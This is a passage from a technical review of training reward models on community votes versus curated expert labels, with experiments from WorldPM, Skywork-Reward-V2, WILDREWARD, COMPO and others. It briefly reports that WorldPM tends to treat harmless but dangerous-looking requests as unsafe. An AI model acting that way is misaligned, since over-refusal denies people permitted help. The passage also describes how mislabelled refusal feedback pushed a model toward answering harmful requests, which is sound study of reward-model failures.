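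As training continued, accuracy stayed steady on the first group and rose slowly on the second, by about the same amount each time the data doubled. Much of what the model learned from the extra millions of votes therefore came from pairs in which a shorter answer had won. Balancing the training pairs by length, as LitBench did, might have achieved the same with less data, but Wang and colleagues did not try this.

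In a further experiment, a language model wrote 256 answers to each prompt from two benchmarks, and WorldPM models from different stages of training picked the best ones. The chosen answers got shorter as training went on. How much training data was enough depended on the instructions given to the language model that judged the answers. On Alpaca Eval, where the judge chooses the best output "from a human perspective", the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model did best after only 600,000 pairs. On Arena Hard, where the judge's instructions ask for helpful, relevant and concise answers, the same WorldPM model kept improving until 10 million pairs.

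Style doesn't fully explain why more votes didn't help. Controlling for style hardly changed the HelpSteer2 results, which also didn't improve with more votes. On the other two preference tests, controlling for style made the larger model look better, but more training data still didn't improve the results. Wang and colleagues call this an open question and suspect that the votes conflict with the test labels in other ways, such as emotional or cultural preferences, which they did not measure.

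Overconfidence probably doesn't explain the flat results. Loss can rise while accuracy stays the same if a model's scores grow too far apart, but the fitted α rescales the scores, with or without the style terms, and the results were still flat.

The test labels could also be too noisy to show any improvement. In an example Wang and colleagues give from Chatbot Arena, a visitor asked for a proof or disproof that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. One response gave a false proof, and the other correctly disproved the claim with a = 2, b = 4, c = 3 and d = 9, since 5 does not divide 13. The visitor chose the false proof, while the WorldPM model scored the correct answer higher. But a few selected examples can't show how common such errors are, and a reward model trained on other data did much better on these Chatbot Arena preferences.

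### Curated data at a similar scale

That model, from Liu, Zeng and colleagues' *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), has 8 billion parameters and agreed with Chatbot Arena visitors 77.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model reached 62.8% after training on 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs. Models can therefore learn a good deal about the visitors' preferences, but they seem to learn little of it from Stack Exchange votes. Part of the gap may arise because the newer model's training data included preferences from similar visitors, although Liu and colleagues removed training pairs whose prompts overlapped with the benchmarks.

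They started with 40 million public preference pairs from more than 40 sources and selected 26 million in two stages. In the first stage, they began with about 80,000 pairs, which people partly checked and language models partly labelled. They then repeated three steps eight times:

1. They trained a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones.
2. For each test pair, they searched the unchecked data for similar pairs. They took up to eight if the model had picked the wrong response, and fewer the surer it was of the right one.
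3. Language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples.

This took the set to about a million pairs. The second stage was automated. A pair could stay if the reward model's preference matched its existing label, and language models judged the rest. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, provided a further check.

Liu and colleagues tested the value of this curation on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting set did not improve the model. Adding curated pairs kept improving the results, with the largest gains in the second stage, which added the most data. After about 290,000 pairs of a training run on the curated data, the model had a higher average score on six benchmarks than the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

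If the errors in the 12 million pairs had been random, the correct labels should gradually have outweighed them. The errors may have been consistent, which is plausible if a few language models with the same biases assigned many of the labels. Or the new pairs may have repeated information already in the starting set. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

It also doesn't show that uncurated votes are useless. Language models wrote at least part of the text in over 99% of the 40 million pairs, so the uncurated pairs are very different from Stack Exchange votes. The 12 million pairs also had to improve on a good starting set, while the WorldPM models had no earlier preference training. A large vote set could add little for a team that already has careful labels and still be valuable to a team that has no other labels.

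Smaller experiments on the first of the eight rounds show how much the checking method mattered. Having language models filter the new pairs, without human examples, raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the language models similar human-checked examples gained 0.9 points over using them without examples. Liu and colleagues then varied what the human annotators had to work with:

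| What annotators could use | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and the qualities to look for | 72.1 |
| Also search engines and language models, under a strict protocol | 74.2 |

The same annotators labelled a different set of pairs in each condition. Before they did so, models trained on these sets had already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the choice of pairs could explain the 0.4-point gain from the simplest labels. The 3.2-point gain in the last row is much too large to explain this way. Human labels helped much more when annotators checked facts and ran code than when they worked quickly from the text alone.

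The last condition also complicates the case for banning annotators from using chatbots, as Nvidia did for HelpSteer3. Liu and colleagues allowed language models as tools but required annotators to make the final judgement. Some of the 3.2 points may therefore reflect the language models' knowledge rather than the annotators'. This may not matter to a team that only wants accurate labels, but a team that plans to use the labels as independent evidence about a language model should be stricter about annotators' use of such tools.

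Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels on many of the 14 million pairs their method had rejected and added these to the training data. The average score over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. As with the WorldPM filter, the filtering models determined the reversed labels. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check this data thoroughly and that it may include noisy preferences.

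### A few hundred errors in the same direction

Chat users' complaints and thanks are another plentiful source of judgements. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on such reactions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with language models. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, a language model found no clear feedback in 82%, negative feedback in 17% and positive feedback in 1%.

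Peng and colleagues had the language model sort users' reactions into five levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction, and discarded most of the neutral ones. This left 186,000 rated responses. Two further steps recovered hidden positive feedback and stopped complaints about justified refusals, such as declining a harmful request, from counting against the assistant.

The correction affected only about 572 responses, or 0.3% of the data. The next table shows what happened when the researchers left it out.

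| Test of the 4-billion-parameter model | With the correction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers a refusal when the request is harmful | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Prefers an answer when the request is harmless | 72.0% | 97.0% |
| General chat | 79.3% | 80.0% |

Without the correction, the model preferred an answer to a refusal in most cases, whether the request was harmful or not. Random flips in 0.3% of the labels would have shrunk preferences by less than 1% of their distance from 50%, too little for any benchmark to detect. These few hundred labels had such a large effect because they all penalised the same behaviour, and presumably because few other labels in the set dealt with refusals. The general chat score did not reveal the problem. A team that judges its labels by their overall error rate could miss a problem like this.

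The final 8-billion-parameter model scored 69.7% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, against 54.0% for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on preference pairs. On RewardBench it scored lower, with 86.0% against 95.1%. Neither result shows that raw user feedback works, because a language model had selected the feedback. Its instructions also let it rate the assistant's answer itself if the user's message was unclear, so some of the ratings treated as user feedback came from the language model.

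Peng and colleagues also compared training sets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other. Accuracy rose with the amount of data, and at each size the set with more users gave the better model. More users probably also bring more topics and ways of asking, so the benefit may not come entirely from having more judges. Adding 10,000 labels from new people would probably help more than adding 10,000 from the same people.

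### Signs that more labels have stopped helping

Using more of the Stanford set of Reddit votes improved a reward model only slightly. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on all 385,000 pairs and on a random tenth of them. The model scored 70.1% on RewardBench with the full set and 68.8% with the tenth.

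The results by category are more informative. With the full set, accuracy rose from 51.6% to 60.4% on chat questions with deceptively good wrong answers, but only from 55.9% to 56.2% on reasoning. More votes helped with planted flaws again, as they had in the WorldPM experiment. (The four category scores average 65.8% for the tenth and 69.4% for the full set, a larger difference than the reported totals suggest.)

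Qi and colleagues also trained on a deliberately chosen tenth of the pairs, which gave 70.6%, slightly better than the full set. They took the pairs in which another language model gave the preferred comment the smallest lead, counting a lead for the rejected comment as negative, so pairs where that model disagreed with the voters came first. This result is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that models trained on such pairs scored below chance, so a team should compare this method with a random tenth of its own data before relying on it.

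A team can look for the same levelling-off by training on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of its pairs, with the same starting model and settings. It should test each model both on held-out votes and on specialist labels from a blind audit. The pattern suggests what to do next:

| Result as the data doubles | Likely reason | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises on votes but not on specialist labels | Voters reward something other than quality | Better filters, or specialist labels |
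| Accuracy rises on neither | The model is too small, or new pairs repeat old ones | A larger model, or prompts of a different kind |
| Loss rises but accuracy doesn't change | The model's scores have drifted too far apart | Rescaling the scores |
| Overall accuracy rises but falls for one kind of prompt | Consistent errors on those prompts | Correcting those labels |

The sizes of the gains also allow a rough forecast. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model gets 30% of specialist-labelled pairs wrong after training on 100,000 vote pairs, 27% after 200,000 and 25.2% after 400,000. The first doubling gained 3 points and the second 1.8, or 0.6 times as much. If each further doubling also gains 0.6 times as much as the one before, the next will gain 1.1 points, and all future doublings together will gain

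> 1.8 × (0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + …) = 2.7 points

The error rate would then never fall below 22.5%, however many votes the team added. Some of this remaining error would come from disagreement among the specialists, which no training data can remove.

Such small gains are hard to measure. If two models disagree on 10% of the test pairs, the margin of error on their difference in accuracy is about 2 points with 1,000 pairs and 1 point with 4,000. Few teams have 4,000 specialist-labelled pairs for testing alone. If doubling the votes makes no detectable difference on the test set, the team should probably spend its money on different labels.

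## Choosing how many domains to cover

Collecting labels in a new domain usually also increases the number of pairs, so if the reward model improves, the team can't tell whether the new subjects or the extra pairs were responsible. A fair test of breadth keeps the total number of pairs fixed, for example by comparing 100,000 pairs from one domain with 100,000 spread over ten. Few published experiments do exactly this, though several come close.

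### One board against a whole site

Wang and colleagues compared forums for WorldPM, using 800,000 pairs from each, and Stack Exchange easily beat Reddit and Quora. They also trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on parts of Stack Exchange: the mathematics board, the programming board (Stack Overflow), and the other 170 or so boards together. In the table, RMB is a benchmark labelled mainly by GPT-4, and the last column averages five tests that have a correct answer.

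| Source of the votes | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Chatbot Arena choices | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 69.0% | 60.9% | 66.1% | 60.2% | 57.7% |
| Reddit | 77.0% | 60.7% | 59.5% | 55.1% | 59.4% |
| All of Stack Exchange | 84.4% | 72.5% | 76.7% | 62.8% | 62.1% |
| Mathematics board only | 83.3% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| Stack Overflow only | 83.3% | 74.9% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 63.0% |
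| All other boards | 85.7% | 72.3% | 76.2% | 62.7% | 62.0% |

The model trained only on votes for mathematics answers did about as well as the one trained on the whole site, even on general chat. Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences transfer across domains. This is plausible for a model that has already learned a good deal about cooking and law from its earlier training on text. It may only need further training to score correct, complete and relevant answers higher, and votes on mathematics answers can provide that as well as any others.

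But if preferences transferred freely between domains, Reddit and Quora should have done well too, since people discuss almost everything on both. Changing the forum moved the RewardBench score by up to 15.4 points, while changing the subject within Stack Exchange moved it by at most 2.4. The table is therefore at least as consistent with the view that how a forum's members write and vote matters much more than the range of subjects. Wang and colleagues come close to this view when they attribute the single-board results to consistent preferences among users within one forum community.

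Their filtering of the Quora votes with another reward model also supports this reading, since it brought the Quora data up to about the level of Stack Exchange on RewardBench. The remaining pairs still came from Quora, so its subjects and writing can't have been the main obstacle. The main obstacle was probably the voters' choices or the kinds of pairs they were choosing between. Moderation may also play a part. Wang and colleagues think Stack Exchange's strict rules remove replies without much substance, which would leave its voters fewer jokes to reward.

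A cleaner experiment would vary the site and the subject independently. Researchers would take mathematics and cooking pairs from both Reddit and Stack Exchange, train a model on each of the four equally sized sets, and see whether the site or the subject made more difference. Stanford's SHP-2 dataset covers both sites, so much of the data already exists.

Wang and colleagues also tested models trained on Stack Exchange, Reddit, Quora and HelpSteer2 on one another's datasets. The Stack Exchange model generalised best of the three forum models, which they take as a sign that Stack Exchange can represent the other sources. Scores are comparable only within the same test set, because noisy test labels lower every model's score. If chance had flipped 30% of the Reddit labels, a model that always predicted the voters' true preference would still score only 70% on them. The result is also consistent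 with both readings, since a model could predict other people's labels well because everybody shares the same preferences or because its own training labels were cleaner.

Broader coverage within a subject made little difference either. Most questions on Stack Overflow concern a few common programming topics, so Wang and colleagues trained another model with extra pairs from the rarer ones. That model scored 1.5 points higher on RewardBench and 1.3 points lower on RM-Bench.

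These results justify choosing the site before the number of subjects, but they don't show that a mathematics board is enough for every purpose. Wang and colleagues don't state how many pairs they used to train each single-board model, and the benchmarks contain mostly chat, code, mathematics and safety questions. A model can do well on such a benchmark and still fail in a specialist domain, as one highly ranked reward model did on the counselling pairs.

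### When the judges and the texts change too

Ivison and colleagues compared votes with other kinds of label, mostly by training policies on them. The average benchmark score was 56.8 before DPO. After DPO, it was 56.9 and 57.8 with two sets of votes, 51.5 to 58.1 with six sets of human labels, and 56.9 to 61.0 with six sets that language models had written or labelled. The sets ranged from about 7,000 to 500,000 pairs.

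For a fairer comparison, they cut three of the larger sets to 60,908 pairs each, the full size of a fourth set, UltraFeedback, and added a smaller set of 20,465 pairs from Chatbot Arena. They also trained policies with PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, using scores from a reward model first trained on the pairs.

| Preference pairs | Who chose the winner | Policy trained with DPO | Policy trained with PPO |
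|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Stack Exchange | Voters | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | A language model | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

Most of the Chatbot Arena policies' decline was in safety, where the score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO. DPO training on the 60,908 Stack Exchange pairs lowered the coding score from 45.1 to 42.4, even though much of the site is about programming, and training on all 500,000 lowered it to 39.6. With PPO the score rose to 46.4. Votes on a subject don't necessarily make a policy better at that subject, and whether they help or hurt can depend on the training method.

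GPT-4's judgement probably isn't the only reason for UltraFeedback's lead. The AlpacaFarm project published one set of preferences from humans and one from GPT-4, and the resulting policies scored 56.2 and 56.9 respectively, even though the GPT-4 set was twice as large. UltraFeedback also has separate GPT-4 ratings for several qualities of each response, and averaging these gave a policy score of 61.0, against 60.3 for a single overall rating. Its prompts come from several collections, so it is useful for testing whether breadth matters.

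Ivison and colleagues trained policies on pairs from one collection at a time. The next table leaves out the smallest collection, which has 811 pairs. It includes three sets of 10,000 pairs drawn from UltraFeedback as a whole, each limited to responses from language models of similar strength.

| Source of the prompts | Pairs | Reasoning | Safety | Following instructions | Average of all skills |
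|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 2,339 | 49.2 | 92.2 | 45.5 | 57.8 |
| UltraChat | 9,929 | 50.6 | 89.9 | 48.1 | 58.6 |
| Evol Instruct | 10,000 | 47.8 | 90.6 | 48.7 | 58.1 |
| ShareGPT | 19,948 | 49.8 | 87.5 | 50.3 | 57.9 |
| Flan | 20,939 | 49.4 | 91.3 | 48.9 | 58.9 |
| Mixed, three sets | 10,000 each | 46.5–48.5 | 90.1–91.5 | 46.2–48.2 | 57.3–58.1 |
| All of UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 50.9 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

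Among the single-source runs, Flan led in truthfulness, and every other collection in the table led in at least one of reasoning, safety, instruction following and factual knowledge. Ivison and colleagues conclude that varied prompts are important. This makes sense for a general assistant, since ShareGPT prompts gave the best instruction following but the worst safety. At about 10,000 pairs, though, the mixed sets did no better than UltraChat or Evol Instruct alone, so the full set's higher average may come from its size. However, choosing between responses of similar quality may have made the mixed sets less informative, so this comparison can't rule out a benefit from breadth.

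### When a larger pool hurts

Ivison and colleagues also compared reward models trained on UltraFeedback alone with reward models trained on a pool of UltraFeedback and five other sets: Nectar, HelpSteer, HH-RLHF, Stack Exchange votes, and pairs of right and wrong mathematics solutions. The pool was four times as large as UltraFeedback, so this comparison doesn't hold dataset size fixed either.

| Measure | UltraFeedback only | Six sets pooled |
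|---|---|---|
| 13-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench | 61.0% | 79.8% |
| Average score of the policy it trained | 62.2 | 61.6 |
| 70-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench | 73.6% | 73.9% |
| Average score of the policy it trained | 62.8 | 61.8 |

The smaller reward model improved by nearly 19 points, but the policy trained with it got slightly worse. Wang and colleagues tested the models in the forum comparison only on reward-model benchmarks, so a 15-point lead on RewardBench may produce a much smaller improvement, or none, in a policy trained with the reward model.

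A pool of training data can improve a reward model in one domain and worsen it in another, and the average score won't show this. The larger reward model's safety score rose from 63.7% to 83.3%, probably because HH-RLHF includes comparisons about harmlessness. Its score on reasoning, which on RewardBench is mostly code, fell from 74.8% to 65.9%. Ivison and colleagues suspect that noisy Stack Exchange votes caused the drop, because a larger model can fit them more closely. The cause remains unclear, because they didn't retrain the model without those votes, and Wang and colleagues' Stack Exchange models did well on the same benchmark.

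Ivison and colleagues trained policies with a 13-billion-parameter reward model that had been trained on UltraFeedback. The policies did worse on a mathematics test when trained on mathematics prompts than when trained on UltraFeedback's own prompts. The researchers think the reward model may have generalised poorly to prompts unlike its training data. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the test's own training set, the policy's accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. A smaller reward model may therefore need labels from every domain in which the policy will train.

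### Communities that disagree

Pooling can also fail because communities prefer different answers. Suppose two communities judge similar pairs of answers, and a reward model trains on both sets of labels with nothing to identify which community supplied each one. It will pick the answer that wins more often in the pooled labels. The table shows its accuracy for two invented cases, with equal numbers of labels from each community.

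| Community 1 prefers A | Community 2 prefers A | Accuracy without the community's name | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 60% of the time | 70% | 70% |
| 80% of the time | 30% of the time | 55% | 75% |

Knowing the community raises accuracy only when the two communities prefer different answers. If they prefer the same answer but to different degrees, accuracy stays the same, though the predicted probabilities improve. If one pair in twenty is like the second row and the rest are like the first, including the community's name raises overall accuracy by only one point, so the average gain can be small even when the communities disagree sharply over a few pairs.

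Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) measured this gain on Reddit in *COMPO*. They chose 187 subreddits in five groups, looking for communities that discuss similar topics but differ in values or rules. For example, one history subreddit demands academic answers with sources and another doesn't. They collected about 1.4 million pairs and trained reward models for each group, with and without the subreddit's name in front of the question.

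They then used DPO to train policies in the same two ways, and asked GPT-4 which of two responses would get more upvotes in the subreddit. In another test, they gave the policy the name of a random subreddit from the same group.

| Group | Reward model without the name | Reward model with the name | Policy with the name beat policy without it | Policy with a random name beat policy with the right one |
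|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 46.1% |

Naming the subreddit improved the reward models by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The gain may be small partly because a model can often guess the community from the question. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to make this guess, and naming the subreddit improved the policy's response less often when the classifier was more confident in the right subreddit.

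The policies changed more than the reward models, perhaps because a policy can write a whole response in a community's tone, while a reward model only ranks two existing comments. Human annotators also preferred the policy with subreddit information, by 46.5% to 37.1%, with the rest ties. The gap was widest on a conservative politics subreddit, at 50.6% to 27.6%, while the history results were mixed. But not all of these annotators belonged to the communities they judged for. They and GPT-4 were predicting votes, so a win means more audience appeal, not necessarily a better answer.

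### How much is local?

*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether labels from other communities help. Its data were 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, and its models learned to tell comments in the top 5% by votes for their subreddit from those below the 70th percentile. Each local model trained on about 4,000 comments from one subreddit, and each pooled model trained on about 60,000 from all 15.

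The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen popular comment above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best pooled model reached 0.73, and its local versions averaged 0.74. A simple statistical model scored 0.65 when pooled and averaged 0.69 when local. Adding votes from fourteen other communities therefore did not make up for the loss of local focus. The best local models' 0.01 advantage is too small to rely on, because their scores varied by about 0.04 between subreddits, but it is impressive that they matched the pooled model with a fifteenth of the data.

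The subreddit's name again added little. When Goyal and colleagues gave one small language model the subreddit's name and description, its score rose from 0.65 to 0.66. It reached 0.71 when they also included the comment that the target was replying to. Some apparent differences in taste between communities may therefore come from missing context, which a team can supply by including the whole conversation in the prompt.

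Language models without this training did worse. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.62 at best, and with a plain prompt the models missed over 80% of the popular comments. Many of the missed comments contained inside references, casual humour or personal experience. A general assistant's reward model may be better if it doesn't favour inside jokes, so a team should decide whether it wants to predict a community's votes before counting these misses as failures. The comments also date from 2016 and 2017. Goyal and colleagues compared comments from different threads without restricting when they were posted, so some of the popularity reflects how many people saw a comment.

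In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) tried to identify how communities differ. They used a large language model to rewrite comments, changing one attribute at a time, such as making a comment more sarcastic while keeping its meaning. Small models trained on these rewrites learned to recognise 19 attributes, nine of style and manner and ten of values such as tradition and achievement. A preference model then learned how much weight to give each attribute in a given context. It gave a lot of weight to verbosity on a subreddit for questions to historians and to sarcasm on one about malicious compliance.

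The historians tended to prefer longer comments, with a correlation of 0.12 between verbosity and preference. On a subreddit for animated images, the correlation was −0.06. Both correlations are weak, but they have opposite signs, so a model trained on both communities' votes would learn a compromise that suits neither.

Li and colleagues trained such models on data from 2022, then tested how well they predicted votes in 45 subreddits, both on data from that year and on data from January 2023.

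| What the model used | Same period | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 80.9% | 56.2% |
| Text and posting times | 83.7% | 68.0% |
| Text, posting times and attributes | 84.9% | 69.3% |

The attributes added just over a point, much like the subreddit names in Kumar and colleagues' experiment. The posting times added more, but partly because they show how long readers had to vote. A reward model has no such information about a newly written answer, so that part of the gain doesn't help train a policy.

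Every model lost at least 15 points on the later data, far more than the attributes added. Communities may have changed their tastes or topics, although a fall to 56.2% within weeks seems too large for that alone. Some comments or threads may have appeared in both the training pairs and the earlier test pairs, which would have made the earlier test too easy. Either way, a team that tests only on pairs from the training period could badly overestimate its model.

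### A leave-one-domain-out test

A team can find out which domains it needs by training without each one in turn. Suppose it has 80,000 training pairs, 10,000 from each of eight domains, and can draw extra pairs when it leaves a domain out. The procedure is:

1. Put closely related communities in the same domain. If one personal finance forum stays in the training set while another is left out, the test will be too easy.
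2. Set aside 1,000 test pairs from each domain, from threads that supply no training pairs.
3. Train one model on 80,000 pairs from all eight domains.
4. For each domain, train a model on 80,000 pairs from the other seven, so that the total stays the same.
5. For each domain, train a model on its own 10,000 pairs alone.
6. Test all three kinds of model on the domain's test pairs.

This takes 17 training runs, so it makes sense to start with a small model. The team should repeat the most important comparisons at full size, since some of the WorldPM gains appeared only in the largest model. The next table gives invented results for three of the eight domains.

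| Domain tested | Trained on the other seven | Trained on all eight | Trained on this domain only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 70% | 71% | 67% |
| Programming | 66% | 72% | 69% |
| Relationship advice | 61% | 62% | 68% |

Labels from the other domains are nearly enough for cooking, so the team could save money by not collecting more cooking labels. Programming needs its own pairs but also benefits from the others, so it belongs in the pool. On relationship advice, a model trained on an eighth of the data beats the model trained on the full pool by six points, which suggests that this community rewards something the others don't. The team could train a separate model for it, put the community's name in front of each prompt, or give its pairs more weight in the pool.

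Small differences need caution. If two models disagree on a share d of n test pairs, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their accuracies is roughly

> margin = 1.96 × √(d / n)

With disagreement on 15% of 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is 2.4 points. The one-point gain on cooking could therefore be luck, but the six-point gains on programming and relationship advice almost certainly aren't. The average over all eight domains is less useful because it can hide a large gap in one domain when the gaps in the other seven are small.

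If the test labels come from votes, the relationship forum may seem to need a separate model only because its voters enjoy harsh jokes, which that model would learn to favor. The team should therefore repeat the test with specialist labels in its most important domains, using pairs from the blind audit that it has kept out of training. This may show that a domain's own votes do harm. If the model trained on the other seven domains agrees with the specialists more often than the model trained on all eight, the team should drop that domain's votes, even if doing so lowers accuracy on held-out votes.

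The same method works for things other than subjects. Citations, for example, are a kind of community vote on scientific papers, and they have the same problem with exposure, because older papers have had longer to collect them and papers in large fields have more potential readers. A team training on citations should compare papers from the same field and year. It could leave one field out of training to test whether the learned preference carries over to other subjects, and leave out the most recent years to test whether it still holds when fashions change. Testing against peer reviewers' judgements would show whether reviewers who assessed the papers in detail agree with the people who cited them. If papers on popular topics get more citations in every field, a model might predict citations well in a new field but still disagree with the reviewers.

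To decide how many domains to cover, the team can hold two or three domains out of all training, then train on 80,000 pairs from one, two, four and all of the remaining domains in turn. Repeating each step with different domains would reduce the risk that a lucky choice, such as the mathematics board, makes one domain look sufficient. If accuracy on the held-out domains stops rising at four, adding more is unlikely to help with requests the team hasn't foreseen, and the only reason to add a fifth is that users will ask about it.

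## Combining a large vote set with a small expert set

If a team trained a reward model on 15 million vote pairs and 7,000 expert pairs together, the expert labels would make up less than 0.05% of the data, and the model would nearly always follow the votes where the two conflicted. Researchers have tried three better ways to use both: training on the votes first and the expert labels afterwards, giving more weight to the vote pairs that help the model agree with experts, and adding artificial pairs to teach the model what the votes leave out.

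### Votes first, expert labels second

Askell and colleagues introduced preference pre-training in 2021 because they expected good human comparisons to stay scarce. They trained an ordinary language model for one pass on millions of comparison pairs from public sites, then on the small curated set at a tenth of the learning rate. About 70% of the public pairs came from Stack Exchange and the rest from Reddit and Wikipedia. The Wikipedia pairs matched a vandalised passage with the version an editor restored.

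They then trained the models on seven other sets: trained workers' comparisons of summaries, a test of picking the most sensible ending to a description, and five sets of moral judgements. With 500 pairs from such a set, the earlier training on public pairs clearly raised accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters, but not for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. Only the summary comparisons are the kind of data that reward models usually train on, and each test used held-out examples from the set the model had just trained on. The experiment therefore shows that public pairs can reduce the number of curated labels needed, but it gives little evidence about new kinds of prompt.

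The public pairs didn't help under every training recipe. When Askell and colleagues used only the preference loss in the first stage, the model did better with very few curated examples but ended up worse than a model that had skipped the stage. The version that worked also trained the model to predict the text of the preferred response:

> total loss = preference loss + language-modelling loss on the preferred response

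The researchers suspect that the preference loss alone teaches shortcuts such as length and word frequency. Training only on the text of the preferred responses made little difference, so the gain needed both the text and the preferences.

They also converted each pair, in which voters preferred A to B, into two new ones. In the first, A with the label "good" beats A with the label "bad", and in the second, B with the label "bad" beats B with the label "good". This raised accuracy after the second stage by about 5 points with 500 curated pairs and 2 points with 5,000. They argue that ordinary pairs teach the model a detailed ranking, which it has to unlearn if the curated labels rank things differently, while "good" and "bad" are cruder and easier to adapt.

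To test this, they gave 676 meaningless symbols a random ranking and trained models on versions of it with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps. Models trained on versions with more swaps then needed more examples to learn the original ranking, and beyond a certain number of swaps they learned more slowly than a model without any earlier training. A vote set that ranks answers very differently from the experts could therefore be worse than no vote set.

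Another variant replaced the rejected Reddit comment with text from a language model. It worked better than human-written pairs on the summaries and the sentence endings, which both contain machine-written text, but the results on moral judgements were mixed.

### WorldPM with three curated sets

Wang and colleagues tested preference pre-training on a much larger scale. They took the WorldPM models, already trained on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, and trained them further on HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (about 100,000) or the public RLHFlow set (about 800,000). For comparison, they trained the same language models on each set without first training them on the votes. They describe all three sets as human preference data, but GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, so HelpSteer2 is the best example here of a small set from trained annotators.

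The table gives some results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with the score without votes first and the score with votes second. OffsetBias consists of pairs in which the worse response reads well but is wrong or off-topic.

| Accuracy on | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias | 78.87 → 86.60 | 81.68 → 82.94 | 83.43 → 85.69 |
| RewardBench reasoning | 88.02 → 96.44 | 92.35 → 95.39 | 95.91 → 96.82 |
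| Chatbot Arena choices | 63.32 → 64.93 | 63.22 → 63.86 | 66.18 → 66.78 |
| Following exact instructions | 58.81 → 57.34 | 57.42 → 57.03 | 62.09 → 62.38 |
| RewardBench safety | 90.68 → 94.53 | 91.76 → 89.46 | 90.88 → 92.03 |

There were 18 such tests. The next table gives the average change in score from adding votes, and the number of tests on which the score fell.

| Curated set | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
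|---|---|---|
| 7,000 pairs | +2.6 points, 3 fell | +3.3 points, 1 fell |
| 100,000 pairs | +1.2 points, 4 fell | +1.4 points, 5 fell |
| 800,000 pairs | +1.3 points, 1 fell | +0.3 points, 7 fell |

Votes helped most when there were few curated pairs. With 800,000 curated pairs, adding votes hardly improved the larger model's average score, and the model got slightly worse at spotting planted flaws (87.89 to 87.47 on OffsetBias) and on one mathematics test (87.81 to 86.20). Many of the drops are small enough to be chance.

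The large gain on OffsetBias came from the votes, which taught WorldPM to spot the flaws this test covers. Wang and colleagues report that the model already scored around 90% before it saw any curated pairs. Training on HelpSteer2 then took away part of that ability, but the version with votes still finished ahead because it had started from a higher score. A team using this method should therefore test its reward model before and after the second stage, since the curated labels can also make it worse.

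The safety results were mixed. With the 7-billion-parameter model, votes raised the RewardBench safety score by nearly four points when the curated set was HelpSteer2, but lowered it by over two points when it was UltraFeedback. With the 72-billion-parameter model, votes changed no safety score by more than 1.6 points. Wang and colleagues suggest the mixed results are linked to WorldPM's tendency to treat harmless requests as unsafe when they look dangerous. A team that cares about refusals needs to cover them in the curated set.

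Votes did not fully replace a large curated set either. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on votes and 7,000 curated pairs did better on most tests of planted flaws and safety than the one trained on 800,000 curated pairs and no votes. But it did worse on every test of human or GPT-4 preferences and on seven of the eight tests with correct answers.

Fifteen million vote pairs may be more than a team needs. Wang and colleagues repeated the second stage with 72-billion-parameter models already trained on 5, 10 or 15 million pairs. Most of the benefit came from the first 5 million. With more pairs, accuracy on questions with correct answers kept rising fairly steadily, while scores on preference tests fluctuated.

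They also used the method for reinforcement learning. They trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on the company's own preference data, one starting from WorldPM, and used each to train a policy. On their own benchmarks, the policy trained with the WorldPM version scored higher in creative writing (78.07 against 73.52), coding (64.51 against 56.63) and following instructions (66.22 against 61.19). Its scores were also about two points higher in mathematics and one point higher on open questions. On public benchmarks, its Arena Hard score was 93.13 against 91.06, while its MT-Bench and Alpaca Eval scores barely differed from the other policy's.

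WorldPM's developers reported these results themselves, and the largest gains are on tests they designed. Those tests follow Arena Hard's method, so part of the gain may come from WorldPM's tendency to score shorter answers higher. The results are encouraging, but having human readers compare the two policies' answers would provide better evidence.

(The two recipes also differ in ways that make them hard to reconcile. Wang and colleagues describe training on plain pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, and it helped them, although Askell and colleagues had found both choices inferior. The newer language models or the larger vote set may explain this. A team should in any case include a run that skips the votes.)

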